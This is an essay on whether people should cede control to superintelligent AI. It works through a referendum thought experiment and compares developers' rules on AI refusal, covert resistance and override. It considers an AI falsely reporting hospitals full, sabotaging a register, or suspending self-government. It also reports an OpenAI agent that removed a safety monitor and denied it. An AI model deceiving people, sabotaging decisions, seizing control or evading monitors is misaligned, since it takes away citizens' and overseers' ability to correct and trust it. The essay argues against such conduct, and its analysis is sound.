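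On November 25, Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees now believe people will cede authority to superintelligent AI, and that in many cases they should do so safely rather than struggle to keep control. The article cites unnamed people familiar with internal discussions and does not give the number of employees who agree. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want AI to make decisions in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". But Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

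Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted humans to surrender free will. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as rejecting any sacrifice of legitimacy or self-determination "at the altar of efficiency or security", and notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by the article it had published.

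Other executives had already criticized the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on November 22 that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that offering people a cure for cancer in exchange for all control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch". Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Altman also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

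Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (Williams, 2026) argues that readers can reasonably infer support for a handover from his writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. The denial doesn't contradict the report about the employees, since staff can hold views that their chief executive rejects. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) raises the separate objection that nobody voted for the project of building machines to replace people, which also applies to Amodei's rivals.

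Castro reports that Amodei accused the article of blurring the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The difference is real, but some tasks are part of governing. An AI that handles a pension claim from beginning to end also decides whether the state will pay someone. A better test would be whether the decision binds other people, and whether somebody who answers to them can overrule it. By that standard, a cancer drug designed by AI raises little concern if human regulators decide whether to approve it.

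### Can several AIs check one another?

Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handover is unpopular but have no better plan. He thinks every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligence. He describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, who wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak thinks this will fail on the current path. The proposal would need a limit on the pace of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set one.

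Using several AIs would reduce some errors. Suppose each of three AIs has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous policy, and the policy needs two approvals. If their errors are independent, the chance of approval is about 0.03%. If all three learned the same mistake from similar training, the chance is still 1%. Rost thinks that several superintelligences with different objectives might make government more resilient and perhaps reduce domination.

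It is harder to see how multiple AIs would end domination. The slave in Simpson's example has three masters who can restrain one another, and he is still a slave. Medieval barons also restrained kings, but this did little to give peasants a say. Three AIs might protect people from any one of them, but people would still depend on the three not making a deal at the public's expense. Parekh expects billions of AIs working for eight billion people, but even that would not be enough if most of the AIs were copies of a few companies' models.

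AIs that check one another could do more to keep people free if people made the final decisions. One AI might examine another's policies, explain the flaws to a human court and show the judges how to test its explanation. The judges could be less capable than either AI, but they would need the practical ability to suspend both, and the country would have to be able to manage without them for a while.

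## What an aligned AI may do when a society chooses badly

People who keep the final say over an AI can use it to do terrible things. Suppose the country in the referendum example runs its ministries with an AI that also answers citizens' questions. The AI is aligned with its developer's published principles, which include caring about people's welfare and respecting their right to govern themselves. Ten million people vote on two proposals.

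Six million people vote for the minority law, under which 500,000 members of a minority would lose the right to vote, publish and own land, and officials would have to compile a register of them.

The hospital policy would keep the country's small hospitals open instead of merging them into larger ones. The AI has correctly forecast that this will lead to 10,000 more deaths over twenty years. Everyone has heard the forecast, and the debate has been long and fair. Most voters still prefer care close to home, and the policy passes.

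The AI could simply carry out these decisions. It could also, in order of increasing force, warn officials, publish its objections, refuse to help, work against the decisions covertly, or override them.

### What the three tests permit

The welfare test favors whichever response leaves people best off, even if that response is deceptive. The AI might falsely report that small hospitals were full, so that ambulances took patients to large ones. Suppose this would save all 10,000 lives, but that if people found out, they would stop trusting medical advice and 40,000 would die as a result. If the chance of discovery is 30%, the expected loss is 12,000 lives, so under the test the AI should leave the hospitals alone. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is 8,000 lives, so the AI should deceive the country. The better an AI is at hiding what it does, the stronger its case for deceiving people,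 which is a good reason to doubt the test.

The non-domination test rules out overriding either decision or covertly resisting it, because citizens can't control a power that they can't stop or don't know about. It permits accurate warnings, which don't interfere with anyone's choice. It also counts against carrying out the minority law, because an AI that compiled the register would be helping the majority dominate the minority. The law fails Pettit's tough-luck test because it singles out members of the minority, who therefore can't put the loss of their rights down to bad luck.

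The relational autonomy test gives similar answers for different reasons. Warnings and published objections help a people reconsider, as long as others can reply. Deception would leave voters debating hospitals that didn't work as they thought. The minority law damages the people's ability to revise its aims, because those with the most reason to object could no longer vote or publish. Young also never thought self-determination entitled a people to dominate its own minorities. The hospital policy leaves everyone free to reopen the question next year.

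A warning can also go too far. If the AI mentioned the 10,000 deaths in every conversation about health until people gave in, it would be running a campaign that nobody else could match. It would do better to publish the forecast once, with its evidence, and bring it up when someone asks a relevant question.

### Is there a right to do wrong?

In 1981 Jeremy Waldron argued that people can have a right to do something wrong. For example, a lottery winner who spends everything on racehorses and champagne may be wrong to give nothing to charity, but nobody else has the right to force the winner to donate. Stilz defends a similar right for legitimate states in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019), arguing that someone can be correct about justice and still have no right to enforce it. *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?* (Wellman 2021) quotes Stilz as saying that people may reject an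 alien state's coercion if it is "not necessary to securing basic justice for others".

This condition separates the two votes. Stilz says in an interview that basic justice includes security, subsistence, core elements of personal autonomy and the freedom to deliberate (Morales-Gálvez 2021, *Territoriality, Sovereignty and Secession*). The minority law takes some of these away, so a right to do wrong doesn't protect it. The hospital policy arguably takes away none of them. Every country forgoes some spending that would extend lives and accepts some deaths when it sets its speed limits.

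Wellman thinks the right Stilz defends is still too broad. He accepts that individuals may object to interference when they do something permissible that reflects badly on them. But he denies that anyone has a right to violate other people's rights, so the comparison with individuals can't show that a state has a right to commit injustice. He also denies that the value of self-determination can establish such a right. Even if it could, he adds, the right would cover only injustices against a state's own citizens. If the small hospitals let a dangerous infection spread abroad, the neighboring countries could complain even if the vote had been fair.

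Whether Wellman's objection applies to the hospital policy depends on who bears the risk. If everyone bears it equally, the policy may be foolish without violating anyone's rights. Suppose instead that 7,000 of the deaths fall on the four million people who voted against the policy, and 3,000 on the six million who voted for it. The opponents then have about a 1 in 570 risk of dying, compared with 1 in 2,000 for the supporters. They might reasonably object that they are dying for the majority's convenience.

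Wellman seems right that self-government doesn't entitle a state to violate rights, but it doesn't follow that anyone who notices a violation may stop it. For example, a thief has no right to your bicycle, but a stranger who suspects the theft may not search the thief's house. So Stilz's distinction between being correct and being entitled to enforce the correct view still matters, especially for an AI that is usually correct.

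A right to do wrong also protects only against interference. The lottery winner can't demand that a disapproving friend help choose the racehorses. So an AI can openly decline to help with a decision and still respect a people's right to make it, provided they can find help elsewhere.

### Respecting a people without obeying its government

Self-determination belongs to a people, and officials only exercise power on its behalf. If a president loses an election and orders the AI to delay the count, the president still holds office for a few weeks, but the order doesn't reflect what the people decided, and obeying it would help the president take the decision away from them.

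Officials with a real mandate can also exceed it. A health minister's authority over hospital budgets doesn't allow them to make the AI search patients' messages for criticism of the government.

The minority law is a harder case, because a majority did vote for it. But the majority is only part of the people, and the law would bar another part from future votes. If a majority could exclude whomever it liked, six million voters could disenfranchise the other four million, and then 3.1 million of those six million could disenfranchise the remaining 2.9 million. After two votes, less than a third of the original electorate would rule everyone else. So respect for majority decisions can't include letting a majority take the vote away from whomever it likes.

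None of this lets the AI treat every bad policy as illegitimate. A civil servant who thinks the hospital policy is a mistake should explain why and then help run the hospitals well. Refusing to schedule nurses would make patients worse off, since the small hospitals would stay open with fewer staff. If the AI disobeyed whenever it expected its own plan to work better, voters' decisions would take effect only when it agreed with them.

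### May it resist in secret?

Some of the people we most admire resisted governments covertly. Historians credit René Carmille, who ran Vichy France's statistical service, with preventing its punch-card machines from identifying Jews. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau. If an AI were ordered to compile a register for a similar purpose, it is hard to believe that making the register useless would be wrong.

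Carmille's case shows that deceiving a government isn't always wrong, but not that developers should build AI systems disposed to do it. Carmille was one official who controlled one service. A model that runs every ministry could sabotage any law it judged unjust, and voters would have no way to tell sabotage from an ordinary failure.

An AI that secretly campaigned against governments it believed were starting an atrocity would also make mistakes. Suppose AI systems review 10,000 serious government decisions, ten of which are the start of an atrocity. They recognize all ten but misjudge 0.5% of the others, or about 50. If they ran a secret campaign in each of these 60 cases, five out of six campaigns would be against governments that had planned no atrocity. A mistaken refusal does less damage, because officials know about it and can argue or find someone else to do the work.

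A rule against covert resistance will sometimes have terrible consequences, because some governments do plan atrocities. But an AI can still do a lot openly. It can refuse to compile the register, help members of the minority understand their legal options, and assist a court that is considering whether to suspend the law.

### Rescuing people who don't want it

Overriding the minority law would go further, and its defenders could say it served self-determination. *Helping Buchanan on Helping the Rebels* (Weltman, 2019) discusses a version of this argument about foreign intervention. Allen Buchanan holds that outsiders may intervene when a regime is about to crush a democratic revolution, because a people under such a regime isn't governing itself anyway. More controversially, he would sometimes let outsiders overrule a newly elected government that was going to prevent later generations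 from governing themselves.

Massimo Renzo replies that we also have to ask what a people wanted in the past, or would want now if it were free to decide. Suppose a hypnotist controls a pacifist who has always opposed killing. If you kill the hypnotist to free the pacifist, you violate the pacifist's self-determination, even though the pacifist wasn't exercising it. Similarly, outsiders may have no right to free a people that would reject their help.

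Weltman answers that a group's wishes are much harder to know than an individual's. The American government badly misjudged how Iraqis would feel about an invasion. In a 1960 treaty, the leaders of Cyprus authorized other countries to intervene if necessary to restore the status quo, but it isn't clear that they spoke for Cypriots then, let alone for those alive today. Thomas Jefferson pointed out in 1816 that two-thirds of the adults living when Virginia adopted its constitution forty years earlier had since died. Before asking what Cypriots want, one also has to decide whether Greek and Turkish Cypriots are one people or two.

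Weltman's tentative solution is what Buchanan calls a "utilitarianism of rights", which Buchanan rejects. On this view, the best arrangement is the one that gives individuals the most self-determination, even if some groups lose out. Weltman also thinks there is a case for going further and treating social justice as the real aim, with self-determination as a means to it.

Suppose the minority law would deprive 500,000 people of self-government for forty years, a total of 20 million person-years. If the AI suspended the country's self-government to repeal the law, it would deprive all ten million people. A one-year suspension would take away 10 million person-years of self-government, less than the law would, but a three-year suspension would take away 30 million. Whether intervention reduces the total loss therefore depends on how soon the AI would give power back, and if it were strong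 enough to take over, nobody could make it return power on schedule.

Weltman's doubts about what groups want also count against the AI. If outsiders often can't tell whether a people would reject their help, they often can't tell whether the help would be welcome either. An AI that talks to millions of citizens may know more about what they want than an invading army does, but it may also have shaped what they told it. Renzo's reply is strongest for the hospital policy, where there is hardly any doubt about what people want because those the AI would be rescuing have just voted against being rescued.

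In the case of the minority law, the minority's wishes matter most. They might beg for intervention, or they might prefer to fight in the courts because they fear what their neighbors would do to them after a takeover. If they oppose intervention, an AI can hardly claim to be acting for their self-determination. If they want it, that is a strong reason for other people to act. Stilz favors international penalties for governments that persistently ignore a minority's justified demands for self-government. The states and courts that impose such penalties are accountable to others and can lift the penalties if they prove mistaken.

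If the government began killing the minority, the case for force would be far stronger, and an act that stopped the killing might be justified even if it wronged the majority. But it would be better for human institutions to have the power to act in such emergencies than for developers to give every copy of a model standing permission to seize control.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as soldiers and officials could refuse in the past. Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether others can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Claude's support for checks and balances isn't supposed to depend on whether the law currently requires them. This guidance comes close to the non-domination test.

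The constitution's absolute ban covers only attempts to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society. The minority law might not count as such an attempt, in which case Claude would have to weigh it against other values. Claude would probably refuse, but the text leaves room for judgment.

OpenAI relies more on instructions from people. *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal and that its models should not pursue it autonomously. They should follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions and a developer's outrank a user's. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) also sets red lines. The models should never facilitate persecution or mass surveillance, and the company won't allow anyone to use them to erode participation in civic processes. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the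 red lines are unchanged in the October 2026 version.

The ban on persecution should stop an OpenAI model from compiling the register. If the minority law also ordered AI companies to help, the ban would conflict with another of the Spec's highest rules, which requires models to avoid breaking the law. Under the 2025 text, a model should default to inaction when two of the Spec's highest principles conflict, so here it should refuse.

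The two companies' rules lead to much the same response to the hospital policy. The updated Spec warns against a model privately deciding "what future society should choose", and says it should raise overlooked consequences and help people reflect. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reason well by their own standards, and to be suspicious of any influence it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. These rules fit the relational autonomy test, and they rule out the kind of deception the welfare test might permit.

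Both companies also rule out covert resistance. Anthropic lets Claude object, suggest alternatives or decline, but not deceive or sabotage. OpenAI's updated Spec requires models to support oversight and shutdown and to flag disagreements, and it forbids them from getting around a prohibition by delegating the work.

AI models are less free to publish their objections than the relational autonomy test would suggest. Anthropic tells Claude, at least for now, to basically rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorization, because it doesn't yet trust Claude's judgment and society has no procedures for handling such reports. In its 2025 text, OpenAI likewise tells models not to enforce law or morality. If a ministry secretly ordered the register, the model could refuse, but the ministry might then switch suppliers without the public ever learning why. A law could help by requiring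 governments to report such refusals to parliament.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligence and will guide the company's models from 2027. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). These requirements would exclude overriding a vote and most kinds of sabotage. However, the officials who want the register are human too, so a rule that humans should be in control doesn't determine whether to help them. The code also covers only Microsoft's own models, and *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out that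 it doesn't bind the other companies' models that Microsoft hosts.

These approaches conflict most over how much a model should judge for itself. A comment in a LessWrong discussion of *Claude's new constitution* reports that some people prefer OpenAI's emphasis on following orders, because they worry that a model with long-term goals of its own will more easily conclude that it has to subvert human control for the greater good. This is a serious risk, but a model that only follows orders can't protect a minority from abuses its developer didn't think to prohibit. A reasonable compromise is to let a model use its own moral judgment when deciding whether to take part in something, but not when deciding whether to stop others from doing it.

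All of these rules leave a lot of power with the companies that write them. OpenAI's highest-level rules can come only from its own Spec. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thinks it is far too early to make Anthropic's document hard to amend. That is sensible while everyone is still learning, but a minority whose safety depends on Claude's refusal then also depends on Anthropic keeping the rules behind that refusal. OpenAI has made a broader pledge against letting a few companies concentrate power, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), but it could withdraw that pledge too.

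### Do models follow these rules?

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behavior might not always match the constitution's ideals. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the updated Spec. A week before the update, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. The agent broke the rules on oversight and honesty that are supposed to prevent covert resistance, although it was not resisting an unjust law.

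There is also some evidence on the other rules. Claude's restrictions have blocked requests from American government users, so refusals do happen, though not always where Anthropic wants them. In the study by Pradhan and colleagues, when Claude Sonnet 5 criticized a user's view one-sidedly, it usually didn't disclose its own position, which falls short of Anthropic's standard for influence. All of this is weak evidence about how a model would respond to the minority law, when a government that depended on the model might insist that the register was lawful, urgent and harmless.

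### When refusal becomes a veto

An AI's refusal becomes a veto when a society has no other way to carry out its decision at a reasonable cost and in time for the decision to matter. Similarly, a pharmacist who refuses to sell a drug inconveniences a few customers if the village has four other pharmacists, but may decide whether anyone there gets the drug if there are no others. Suppose the AI refused to run the small hospitals. If another system could take over in a month, the policy could still go ahead. But if replacing the AI took three years, the hospitals might close in the meantime, and the AI would have reversed the vote without deceiving or threatening anyone.

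Anthropic partly anticipates this problem. It warns that refusals can be unsafe if Claude uses them as leverage, and says Claude should aim to avoid taking part rather than to steer the outcome. An AI that offered to run the hospitals only if parliament merged half of them would break this rule. But when a country has no alternative to the AI, even a refusal not meant as leverage steers the outcome. OpenAI's default to inaction has the same limitation, because inaction is safe only when somebody else can act.

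In its 2025 text, OpenAI gives developers wide latitude partly because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose business in an open market. But if every supplier had the same rule against helping small hospitals, switching suppliers would not save the policy.

When people refuse to carry out a law, the outcome depends on how many of them find it intolerable, and each of them has to live in the country afterward. Suppose compiling the register takes at least 6,000 of the government's 10,000 clerks. If 3,000 refuse, the other 7,000 can still compile it, but if 5,000 refuse, it fails. If 10,000 copies of one model do the work instead, they will probably all refuse or all comply.

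Letting the government compel the model to obey, as the Pentagon threatened to do with Claude, would remove the veto but also the minority's protection. It would be better to make sure the country can manage without the model. If a model refuses, contracts could require its supplier to hand over the records for essential services and keep those services running during the transition, with an exception for work that violates basic rights. Developers could publish their refusal rules before a ministry comes to depend on their models, and governments could keep enough trained staff to run the hospitals themselves.

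A government with those staff could also try to enforce the minority law without the AI. It would then need 6,000 clerks willing to compile the register.
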